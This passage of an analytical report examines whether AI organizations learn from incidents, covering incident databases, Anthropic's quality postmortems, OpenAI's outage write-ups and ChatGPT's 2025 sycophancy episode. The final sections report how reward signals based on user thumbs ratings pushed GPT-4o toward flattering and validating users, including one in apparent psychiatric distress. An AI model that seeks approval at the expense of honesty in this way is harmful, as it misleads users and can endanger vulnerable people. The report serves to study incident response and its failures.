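| Financial or market measures, such as compensation | 12.6–15.8% |
| Training and support for staff, users or victims | 10.8–16.5% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

Investigation was the most common label in every database, with 482 entries in the AI Incident Database, 399 in AIAAIC and 1,369 in the OECD's monitor. Together, these make up about a third of all classified entries. Denial received 288 labels. Organizations appear to investigate their failures far more often than they deny them.

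The figures don't support that reading, because they include steps taken by anyone involved. A victim's lawsuit against a company, for example, need not change how the company works. The investigation label is also ambiguous. Popchanovska and colleagues defined it as an analysis of what caused the incident, but the model received only the label names, so it could have applied this one to a police inquiry as well as to a company's review of its own testing.

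Denial is also harder to count. In a check on 300 entries, the model and one of the two human annotators both chose the investigation label for 46 entries and disagreed about 7. They both chose denial for 15 entries and disagreed about 27. Popchanovska and colleagues think the true share of denials is higher than they found, because a company that stays silent rarely generates an article. Engineering fixes are probably undercounted too, because companies usually make them in private, while lawsuits and fines are public.

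The share of articles in which the model found no response also varied by database, from 5% in the AI Incident Database to 18% in AIAAIC and 35% in the OECD's monitor. Differences in how companies behave are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the databases contain different kinds of articles and the model also recorded "no response" when an article didn't describe an actual AI incident.

Popchanovska and colleagues say they did not check whether anyone carried out a reported action or whether it worked. Journalists often describe plans and completed changes in the same words, and the study counts both. It also used only the first article linked to each entry. An investigation as long as those at the New York teaching hospital would usually finish too late for the first news story.

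Restrictions are the category closest to a patch. In 2023, after a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report the steps it had taken. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several of the violations and restored the service that spring. The block protected Italians for a few weeks. Any learning would have been in the changes OpenAI made before restoring the service, which the label "restriction" doesn't describe.

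### Who takes responsibility

Richards and colleagues analyzed all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025, and 4,743 reports. Since 2023, the database's editors had been tagging reports that contained a response, which at that time meant an official public response from an organization that had allegedly developed or deployed the system. They had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, or 5% of all incidents.

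When the researchers read the 163 tagged reports, only five met the definition, which required an official statement by the organization responsible. Most of the others recorded what victims, campaigners or lawmakers had done, or quoted a company spokesperson answering a journalist. Popchanovska and colleagues counted any step by anyone, and found a response in 95% of the articles they took from the same database. The two results are compatible, but someone could cite the 95% figure to show that AI failures nearly always get a response, or the five reports to show that AI companies hardly ever give one.

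The official responses included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. The maker of a security robot published a report after the robot collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping center, and Google issued a statement after its Gemini chatbot produced images of racially diverse Nazis. Richards and colleagues found that in the official responses, companies said they intended to learn and improve but did not explain what they were learning or what they would do differently. Judged by the five tests, the responses fail on both cause and action. Five responses are too few to characterize an industry, though, and companies may have published better accounts that nobody submitted.

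The less formal replies often shifted the blame. When Sports Illustrated was accused of running AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, its publisher said that an outside supplier had provided the articles and had assured it that humans wrote them. A sepsis prediction system made far more errors in one hospital than its advertising suggested, and its developer said that customers could tailor the model themselves. Both points may have been fair, but neither describes a change that would prevent another failure.

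Richards and colleagues found that responses were less common when it was obvious who was responsible. The same organization had both built and deployed the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or deployed the system made up 9.4% of the database, but 29% of those with a tagged response. By these figures, about 4% of the first group had a tagged response, compared with about 15% of the second.

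Most of the incidents with no known developer or deployer involved deepfakes, and the tags recorded how people other than the developer or deployer reacted. In one case, students at a New Jersey high school circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates. Parents organized meetings, the police opened an investigation, the school taught students about the consequences of misusing AI, and the state committed to drafting a new law. Two members of Congress reintroduced a bill on such images. The school and lawmakers may well have learned from the incident, but the 21 tagged reports on it are not evidence that any AI company changed anything.

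Outside pressure seems to affect how companies respond. In seven of the incidents with responses, a company harmed users of a system it had both built and deployed. Authorities held the company to account in three, sometimes under existing trade or data protection law. In the other four, the response was mostly slight, such as a statement or the temporary removal of a feature. Organizations may also get better treatment than individuals. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay offended its users, but opened an official inquiry within a month when another of its systems harmed an organization. These comparisons suggest patterns to look for, but they involve too few cases to settle much.

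### Variants and repeated failures

AI systems can fail in the same way thousands of times, and giving each failure its own database entry would soon overwhelm the editors. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a facial recognition system at a checkpoint that keeps misidentifying people. Its solution was to record later cases as variants of the first. A variant has the same causes as a known incident, does similar harm and involves the same AI system. Each variant is numbered under the original incident, so the third variant of incident 50 would be AIID:50.3.

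Variants could also help companies learn. The AI Incident Database announced them partly as a way to collect large sets of inputs that had led to harm, which developers could use to test new models. In the invented example of the medical assistant, such a set might have included the questions about drug combinations that the company's tests lacked.

However, recurrence here includes more than variants. If the invented company had released its friendlier prompt untested, an editor reading the news would have seen a new kind of harm and could not have known that both edits had skipped the same tests. The two airline accidents that came from pressure to leave on time would not have been variants either.

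Popchanovska and colleagues describe three court filings that show how much the boundaries of a "variant" matter. A federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. A lawyer in Utah was later sanctioned over cases invented by ChatGPT, and two law firms had to pay $31,000 after a similar filing in California. The Utah filing could be a variant of the New York one, but the California filing could not because the lawyers had used other AI tools, even though nobody had properly checked the citations in any of the three filings before they reached the court.

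These cases also cast some doubt on the founding argument for the database. The New York case became famous among lawyers, so the later failures are hard to blame on a lack of shared memory. Knowing about a mistake helps only if somebody changes how the work is done. Neither the New York record nor the later ones mention any lasting change at a law firm, beyond one lawyer's promise not to use ChatGPT again without checking its output and the dismissal of a law clerk.

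Even the strict test for variants is hard to apply, because editors rarely know the cause. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a 2025 paper by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues about the database's first years, gives the example of two crashes involving the same car model. The crashes might have different causes, such as sudden braking on a highway and a misread stop sign, but the reports often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart. Richards and colleagues counted 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes, but we can't tell from the count alone how many of them share a fault.

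When the cause is unclear, Atherton and McGregor advise editors to call two events "related incidents" instead, and they warn against treating this link as proof of a common cause. Editors may also give a repeated failure its own entry if merging it would hide something important. Sidhu and colleagues say the field has not yet solved the problem of whether to count repeats as one incident or many.

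*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes a method for matching new reports to existing incidents with a similar meaning. This should help editors find earlier coverage of the same event faster. It is less likely to connect incidents that look different but share a cause, because the cause usually isn't in the reports.

### Why a falling rate may not mean fewer failures

Even if everyone agreed on what to count, the totals would be hard to interpret. Suppose the databases record 40 incidents involving chatbots in a year when people use chatbots 100 million times, and 60 incidents a few years later, when people use them 300 million times a year. The count has risen by 50%, even though the rate has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2 incidents per million uses.

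This looks like good news until we consider the incidents that nobody recorded:

recorded rate = true rate × share of incidents recorded

If the databases captured 20% of incidents in the first year and 10% in the later one, nothing has improved.

| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 40 | 60 |
| Uses | 100 million | 300 million |
| Recorded incidents per million uses | 0.4 | 0.2 |
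| Share of incidents recorded | 20% | 10% |
| True number of incidents | 200 | 600 |
| True incidents per million uses | 2 | 2 |

If the share of incidents recorded had stayed at 20%, there would have been 300 incidents in the later year, and the true rate would have halved to 1 per million. If the share had fallen to 5%, there would have been 1,200 incidents, and the rate would have doubled to 4 per million. The recorded counts of 40 and 60 are consistent with all three cases.

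Nobody knows what share of AI incidents the databases record, or whether that share is rising or falling. It could fall because journalists lose interest in familiar kinds of failure or because volunteers can't keep up. It could rise if more people submit reports or if laws require companies to disclose incidents. Fatal airline crashes are much easier to count because they are hard to miss. Anyone looking for evidence of learning in AI incident totals would also need to avoid the kind of false patterns that Bennett and Snyder found in random data.

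*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use, which combines user numbers, spending and the volume of text that models process. Use has grown substantially faster than incidents, and this result held up when the researchers varied their assumptions. But they call the incident index "very noisy" and claim to have found only the general direction. The index counts lawsuits and blocked attempts at misuse as well as actual harm, so a company that gets better at catching misuse would seem to have more incidents.

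Uneven coverage matters less for identifying types of failure, because a single well-documented case shows that a type of failure can happen, however many similar cases went unrecorded. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) cites one study that used 321 incidents to classify privacy risks and another that used 283 to classify ways AI systems fail.

### Which of the five tests the databases can inform

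The databases rarely record the causes of an incident beyond its immediate trigger. When Paeth and colleagues wrote their paper, the AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents, of which 188 had labels for their technical causes, some marked only as possible. Paeth and colleagues add that some facts can never be recovered, for instance because a system didn't log them, so even mandatory reporting would leave gaps.

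People can learn much more from an incident when someone has investigated it. Richards and colleagues describe a study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Its author identified 24 sources of risk, some technical and others organizational or cultural. Regulators had published detailed reports on that crash, but most entries in the database have no such reports. Sidhu and colleagues likewise caution that collecting incidents does not by itself produce learning.

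The databases contain a little information about what companies did after an incident and how broadly their fixes applied. Entries often name the fixes that a company announced, which we can rank by strength. For example, the record of ChatGPT falsely describing a Norwegian man as having murdered two of his sons included a change that made ChatGPT search current news articles for information. That change is broader than correcting what ChatGPT said about one man. But if an entry mentions only an apology, we can't conclude that the company did nothing else, because it may have changed its tests or its release process without telling a journalist.

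Incident databases are weakest at recording whether companies follow through. CNET, a technology news site, published AI-written articles and eventually corrected more than half of them. In January 2023 it told staff that it would stop using AI to write articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again. A database entry based on news coverage from January would have shown a strong response. Atherton and McGregor make it optional for editors to note later developments, so a missing update doesn't mean that a company kept its promise.

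The databases are most useful as a source of leads on recurrence. Detroit's police changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit, and the AI Incident Database attaches their response to two separate entries. Someone who reads both entries can ask what the arrests had in common and why the police did not make the changes after the first, whereas either entry alone might make the arrest look like an isolated mistake. An outsider would need records from the police to answer those questions and to find out whether false arrests became rarer relative to the number of searches.

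## Do reports on degraded AI services show the same causes returning?

Outages and gradual declines in quality rarely appear in the AI incident databases, so the best evidence on them comes from the companies themselves. In September 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic published detailed postmortems about periods when its Claude models gave worse answers. Outsiders can compare the two to check whether a weakness that Anthropic promised to fix after the first incident also contributed to the second.

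### Three infrastructure faults in 2025

In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traced the complaints to three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing some servers for a version of its Sonnet 4 model that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. From August 5, about 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers by mistake. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across machines, and the share climbed to 16% in the worst hour of August 31. After one request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted.

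The second fault was a wrong setting on some servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that almost never belong in an answer. As a result, Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The third fault was in a compiler, a program that turns engineers' code into instructions for a chip. A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability, then picking from the most likely ones. To save time, Anthropic found the most likely tokens with an approximate method, which was supposed to make mistakes only near the bottom of that list. The compiler fault sometimes made this method drop the most likely token of all. A model completing "the capital of France is" could then not pick "Paris", only other cities.

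In December 2024, engineers had noticed that the most likely token occasionally went missing, and they added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had solved the underlying problem, but this exposed users to the fault in the approximate method, which the workaround had also been hiding. The August failure was therefore a recurrence after a patch. This time Anthropic chose a strong fix by abandoning the approximate method altogether and accepting a small loss of efficiency.

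Anthropic's evaluations, the sets of tasks it uses to measure a model's performance, missed the decline. McAllister gave several reasons. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so its overall scores barely moved. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not reported. The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made the complaints seem contradictory. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, credited detailed user reports with helping the company find the first bugs.

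Most of the promised actions concerned evaluations. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who objected to this focus and noted the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. A unit test could give the selection method a list with a known winner and block the release if the winner was missing from the result. A general evaluation can catch the same fault only if Claude's answers get noticeably worse. But the compiler fault came and went depending on what else was running, so a simple unit test might also have missed it.

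### Three product changes in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explained another run of complaints. This time the faults were in the software around the model.

Claude can reason at length before it answers, and an "effort" setting controls how long. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. In its tests, medium effort had been slightly less capable and much faster for most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. They could raise the setting, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. Anthropic restored the old default on April 7 and said lowering it had been the wrong tradeoff.

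On March 26, Anthropic released a change to Claude Code that was meant to make old sessions cheaper to resume. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so it can see why it made each edit. The change was supposed to clear the old reasoning once if a user had been away for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, leaving Claude with almost no record of why it had chosen its approach. Users found Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

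On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt because its new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy. The instruction limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 in its final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. After complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. They removed the instruction on April 20.

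The last change closely resembles the invented case of the medical assistant, except that Anthropic did test its prompt, but not with the test that would have shown the damage. A drop of this size is also easy to miss. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of 500 tasks. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points, for one run and about 2.9 points for the difference between two independent runs. A real drop of 3 points would therefore look like noise. Each run would need about 1,900 tasks for the drop to be twice the standard error.

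### Did the same weakness return?

| What Anthropic promised in September 2025 | What it reported in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluations that better separate working systems from broken ones | Evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems, and weeks of testing missed the effect of the length limit |
| Quality evaluations that run continuously on live systems | The servers were fine, but Claude Code was not, and some staff used a test version that differed from the public one |
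| Better tools for investigating users' complaints | Complaints from early March were hard to tell from normal variation, and the reasoning bug took over a week to confirm |

One contributing cause, weak detection, probably returned. In both years Anthropic had many evaluations but they missed the problem, overlapping faults gave users conflicting symptoms, and users did much of the detecting. Anthropic's engineering guidance on evaluations warns developers about this situation, in which users report that a product feels worse and the team is "flying blind".

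An outside user may have documented the 2026 decline before Anthropic explained it. *Claude Code Was Broken for 6 Weeks* (Rentier Digital, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that the director of AI at the chipmaker AMD filed an audit of 6,852 sessions on April 2, three weeks before the postmortem. Anthropic had dealt with the effort setting and the reasoning bug by April 10, and the length limit did not exist until April 16, so the delay is less damning than the blog suggests.

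It is also possible that the September fixes worked and a different layer then failed for the first time. Anthropic needed weeks to find the faults in its servers in 2025, but in 2026 it could "immediately confirm" that the servers were unaffected. The continuous checks it had promised may be the reason, although Anthropic did not explain how it confirmed this. A check that sends single questions to the live model could not have caught a bug that appeared only in Claude Code sessions left idle for an hour. The tests had shown that lowering the effort setting slightly reduced quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind.

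Whether the same cause returned depends largely on how we word it. Weak checks on the servers did not return, as far as an outsider can tell, but in two of the three cases Anthropic again released changes that harmed quality in ways its tests could not detect. This broader wording is closer to what users care about, but it fits almost any fault that reaches the public. The September response was probably too narrow, because Anthropic improved its checks on the layer that had just failed and left similar gaps in the product built on top of it.

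The faults did not clearly get shorter from 2025 to 2026 either. In 2025, the misrouting lasted 30 days and the other faults between 8 and 18. In 2026, the lower effort setting lasted 34 days, the reasoning bug 15 and the length limit 4.

Most of the faults may share a more specific cause, pressure for efficiency. All three changes in 2026 were meant to save time, computing or text, and two of the three faults in 2025 involved techniques for making the models run faster. When Anthropic gave up the approximate method in September, it wrote that "Model quality is non-negotiable, so we accepted the minor efficiency impact." In March it made the opposite choice and accepted slightly lower quality for speed. Six faults are too few to show that pressure for efficiency contributed. But the airline that traced two dissimilar accidents to its push for on-time departures did so by asking what they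 had in common. Anthropic may have done the same privately, but its April postmortem does not mention the September one.

### What happened to the April promises

Anthropic's second list of corrective actions was more specific than its first. Under the second list, more staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and every change to the system prompt would go through a broad set of evaluations for each model. Any change that might reduce the model's intelligence would get a waiting period, wider tests and a gradual release.

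The rule for prompts is a strong action if the release software enforces it, and a weaker one if engineers have to remember it. The rule for changes that might reduce intelligence covers a whole class of failure, but someone has to recognize that a change carries that risk. Engineers thought of the March 26 change as a simple efficiency improvement, so they might not have applied the rule to it.

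Anthropic also promised to improve Code Review, its automated system for finding bugs. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) shows that by March 9 Anthropic was already running this system on nearly every code change. Less than three weeks later, the reasoning bug got past Code Review, human reviewers and several kinds of test. Anthropic then reran the review on the faulty code with access to more of the surrounding software. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. The newer model's result is encouraging, but it is one success on a change already known to be faulty, and it doesn't show how many other bugs the reviewer would miss.

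*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) gives some later evidence on whether the team followed through. In this July conversation, team members Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar said that a designated owner has to approve every change to the system prompt and that each model now has its own prompt. After an incident, the team adds the code changes that caused it to a test set for the automated reviewer, so that future versions of the reviewer cannot get worse at catching them. This is a lasting change in routine, although it will help the reviewer catch repeats more than failures that merely resemble them.

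Wu said "We don't have complete confidence" when asked whether the team could be sure that a prompt change was an improvement. The team had by then cut the prompt for its newest models by 80%, a far bigger change than the single instruction that caused problems in April.

The other account, *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026), is from October. It describes a process in which failed tests and unresolved findings from the automated reviewer block a change. New features go first to Anthropic's employees, then to users on an early release channel, and later to everyone else. This fits the promise of gradual releases. It is weaker evidence that more staff use the public version, because employees who try features early are running a different one. In March, an experiment that ran only inside Anthropic was one of two things that hid the reasoning bug from its engineers.

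Wang and colleagues also provide an outcome measure, the share of merged code changes that the team had to reverse. Between June and September, this share fell by more than 40%, while the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled. The share accounts for the increase in changes, but users are affected by the total number of faulty ones. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reversals would have risen by 20%, because 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Engineers also reverse only the faults they notice, so a team that became worse at spotting subtle declines in quality would report fewer reversals too.

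The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the team's claim that nobody has a complete picture of the code in their head. That could matter for failures like the reasoning bug, which arose where three systems met. Human reviewers missed that bug too, so relying more on people would not necessarily have helped.

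The reasoning bug also stopped Claude Code from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic thinks is why some customers reached their usage limits early. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* for Claude Code, a later version shows users how often each session reuses stored text. The entry doesn't link this feature to the incident, but it would make a similar bug easier for users to notice.

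### OpenAI's outages in 2026

OpenAI's evaluations also failed in 2025 to stop an update that made ChatGPT too flattering. The failures on its status page are simpler ones, in which requests slow down or return errors. For some of these, OpenAI publishes a short account of the cause and the planned fixes. Five such accounts from 2026 show how causes can repeat, though they are not a representative sample.

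One of the five reports, by OpenAI (2026), concerns missing audit logs, which are the records business customers keep of who changed what in their accounts. The other four cover outages on March 4, June 2, July 23 and July 25.

| Incident | Trigger | Main corrective actions |
|---|---|---|
| Audit logs lost, November to February | Engineers split up a large service and left out a setting | Report failed log entries; add alarms for drops in each type of entry |
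| March 4 | Queued changes to computing capacity all ran at once after a pause | Keep queued changes from running in large batches; make paused systems easier to see |
| June 2 | A configuration change flooded a shared service with connections | Better checks and gradual release for configuration changes; more protection for shared services |
| July 23 | A supplier's network maintenance cut off traffic to a region | Let other regions take over; automate the rerouting of traffic |
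| July 25 | A configuration change did not match the version of a service already in use | Check changes against service versions; watch for longer before releasing to everyone; repair the system that blocks bad changes |

The two configuration changes are the clearest candidate for a recurring cause. In June, OpenAI said it was strengthening its checks on such changes and its use of canary deployments, which release a change to a small part of the system first. Fifty-three days later, another configuration change disrupted logins across ChatGPT, the company's programming tool Codex and its service for developers. OpenAI again promised stronger checks and earlier detection during a release. Its write-ups don't show whether the June work was unfinished, covered different kinds of configuration, or was in place and failed.

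We can learn little from the number of such outages alone. In Google's analysis of its own postmortems, configuration changes triggered 31% of outages. If the same share applied at OpenAI and its outages were independent, the chance that at least two out of five would start this way is 1 − 0.69⁵ − 5 × 0.31 × 0.69⁴, or about 49%. The July outage is informative because OpenAI had recently promised to make that kind of failure less likely.

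The March and July incidents had a less obvious similarity. In both, people or safeguards had stopped a process, but automation later carried out instructions it should have dropped. In March, a safety mechanism paused some automated scheduling, but other software kept queuing changes based on out-of-date information, and they all ran when the pause ended. On July 25, engineers undid the bad configuration and tried to block it, but the block did not work properly and an automated system reinstalled the configuration about an hour and a half later. Because the systems were different, OpenAI could have made the March fix exactly as promised and still had the July failure. Someone reading the two write-ups together might have proposed a wider fix, such as making every automated system check that an instruction is still valid before acting on it.

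The July 23 outage fits neither pattern. It began at a supplier, and OpenAI's response was mainly to depend less on any one region. That is sensible, because OpenAI cannot redesign its supplier's maintenance system.

By the five tests, the write-ups do best on cause. The account of the lost logs explains the missing setting, a separate fault that disabled the monitoring, and the lack of any alarm for a fall in the number of entries. A customer noticed the problem about three months after the change. The write-ups are less good at explaining why a known weakness remained. Some of the actions would be strong barriers, such as stopping queued changes from running in large batches. Many others begin with "improve", "strengthen" or "expand" and have no clear end, wording that Lunney and colleagues advise against.

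Follow-through is easiest to judge for the audit logs, because OpenAI listed most of those fixes as complete. For both July outages, it listed improvements it had implemented or was working on, without saying which were which. The write-ups also don't include the number of requests affected, so outsiders can't calculate whether outages became rarer relative to use.

OpenAI's write-ups still give more information about causes than some of Anthropic's notices. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) gives the times of an outage on June 16 and an error rate of around 10%, but no cause or corrective action. In August, Anthropic reported in *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) that it had identified the cause of another outage, but did not say what it was. Either outage could have shared a cause with an earlier one. A count of repeated causes on the two status pages could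 therefore be higher for OpenAI simply because OpenAI published more causes.

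## Did fixes to ChatGPT and Grok prevent related failures?

A chatbot can flatter a troubled user or praise Hitler while its servers are working normally, so engineers can't detect these failures by counting failed requests, as they can in an outage. OpenAI and xAI both had failures of this kind in 2025 and published explanations. Enough has happened since then to judge how well their fixes prevented related failures.

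### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the chatbot had become sycophantic, seeking their approval at the expense of helping them. It told people they were geniuses, and some of its answers were dangerous. One user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technology officials, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth.

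OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's main postmortem, traces the change to reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and OpenAI chooses how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

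Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal prefers an honest answer and the thumbs prefer a flattering one.

| | Primary signal | Thumbs | Total if thumbs count for 10% | Total if thumbs count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Neither answer has changed, and the primary signal still scores the honest one higher. But once thumbs ratings count for more than a third of the total, training pushes the model toward flattery. The real update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination had caused the flattery.

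OpenAI's evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching this problem because it measured users' immediate approval, the same thing training had pushed the model toward. Averages also hide rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 70 people in a test with 100,000 users. Some of them might have loved the new version, and even if all of them had disliked it, they would have been too few to noticeably change the average rating.

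Before each release, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model and judge how it feels, and this informal check did find a problem. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought this version, known internally as HH, was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. But people in the A/B test had preferred HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, and OpenAI released it.

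The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although some had said the model "felt" slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside formal testing, but the postmortem would then understate what the company knew.

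The risk was also not new. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. In Argyris and Schön's terms, OpenAI's espoused theory was that ChatGPT should not flatter people, but its theory-in-use was to follow usage figures over testers when the two disagreed.

### What OpenAI promised

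OpenAI patched the problem quickly. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring an earlier version of the model on Monday, which took about a day. Its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer postmortem followed on May 2 and promised to:

- block a launch over problems with behavior, such as deception or personality, even if the A/B results look good;
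- make tests for sycophancy part of the release process;
- give more weight to testers' judgment, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release;
- improve its evaluations and A/B tests, and check models more thoroughly against the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

The first promise goes beyond the incident that prompted it, because it reverses the rule OpenAI had used to overrule its testers. Its strength depends on how the company applies it. OpenAI set no threshold at which testers' misgivings would stop a release, so somebody still has to argue for delaying a popular product.

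OpenAI's rollback removed the most sycophantic version of ChatGPT but left a milder case of the same fault as the default for hundreds of millions of people. The company went back to a version from late March, known as GG, and described its answers as more balanced. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding.

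### What outsiders can check since

In July 2025, Georgetown Law found that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether it had kept its promises. OpenAI had not said who approved the April update, what score a model needed for release, or how it had tested its fixes. Experts had told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

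OpenAI trained its next major model, GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's testing and risks, says that system prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does. OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

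Training a model to be less sycophantic is a much stronger fix than adding a line to a prompt, and OpenAI measured the effect, which few of the organizations in this reference have done. But OpenAI trained the model to lower one sycophancy score, tested it with another score of its own, and did not explain how different the two were. A model could learn to avoid the kinds of flattery that the scoring detects and keep subtler ones. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post in the thezvi newsletter, said that GPT-5 had improved but that its sycophancy "still isn't great".

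In its May postmortem, OpenAI wrote that the April model had not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It named mental health and emotional over-reliance as concerns. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not made that work part of its release process. Three months after the postmortem, it released GPT-5 without testing for unhealthy attachment to the chatbot or checking how it answered people with signs of delusions or mania.

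It added both tests in October and ran them on the older model as well. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of answers that complied with its policies:

| Test | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |

By this measure, the August model gave an unacceptable answer in almost three quarters of the mental health cases. Its failure rate in ordinary use was lower, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly. That choice also makes the October model look better than it should, since questions picked because one model fails them will usually be easier for a different one. Unacceptable answers fell by 90% or more on these tests, but by 65–80% in OpenAI's broader estimate.

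The August release was probably a recurrence. The trigger was different, but OpenAI had again released a default model without testing for a risk that its own staff had identified. It was milder than the April case because OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-5 card that it was still learning to measure emotional dependency and mental distress, and because GPT-5 was safer than the model it replaced. OpenAI then closed the testing gap in two months, without being prompted by another public scandal about a particular update.

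Outside tests generally found improvement. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a team from Common Sense Media and Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but couldn't notice harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. An MIT laboratory also found significant improvement in simulated crises. GPT-5 still did poorly when people said they felt addicted to chatbots.

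Lawsuits are harder to interpret because they come months after the events, so a growing number of them doesn't show that later fixes failed. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. One was Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and died in April, and whose parents sued in August. His conversations began before the April 25 update, so that update can't fully explain his case. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, a weakness separate from the update.

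OpenAI had also been slow to notice the harm. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. The company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. OpenAI now looks for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and can alert parents. These changes should help it notice related failures sooner, whatever causes them.

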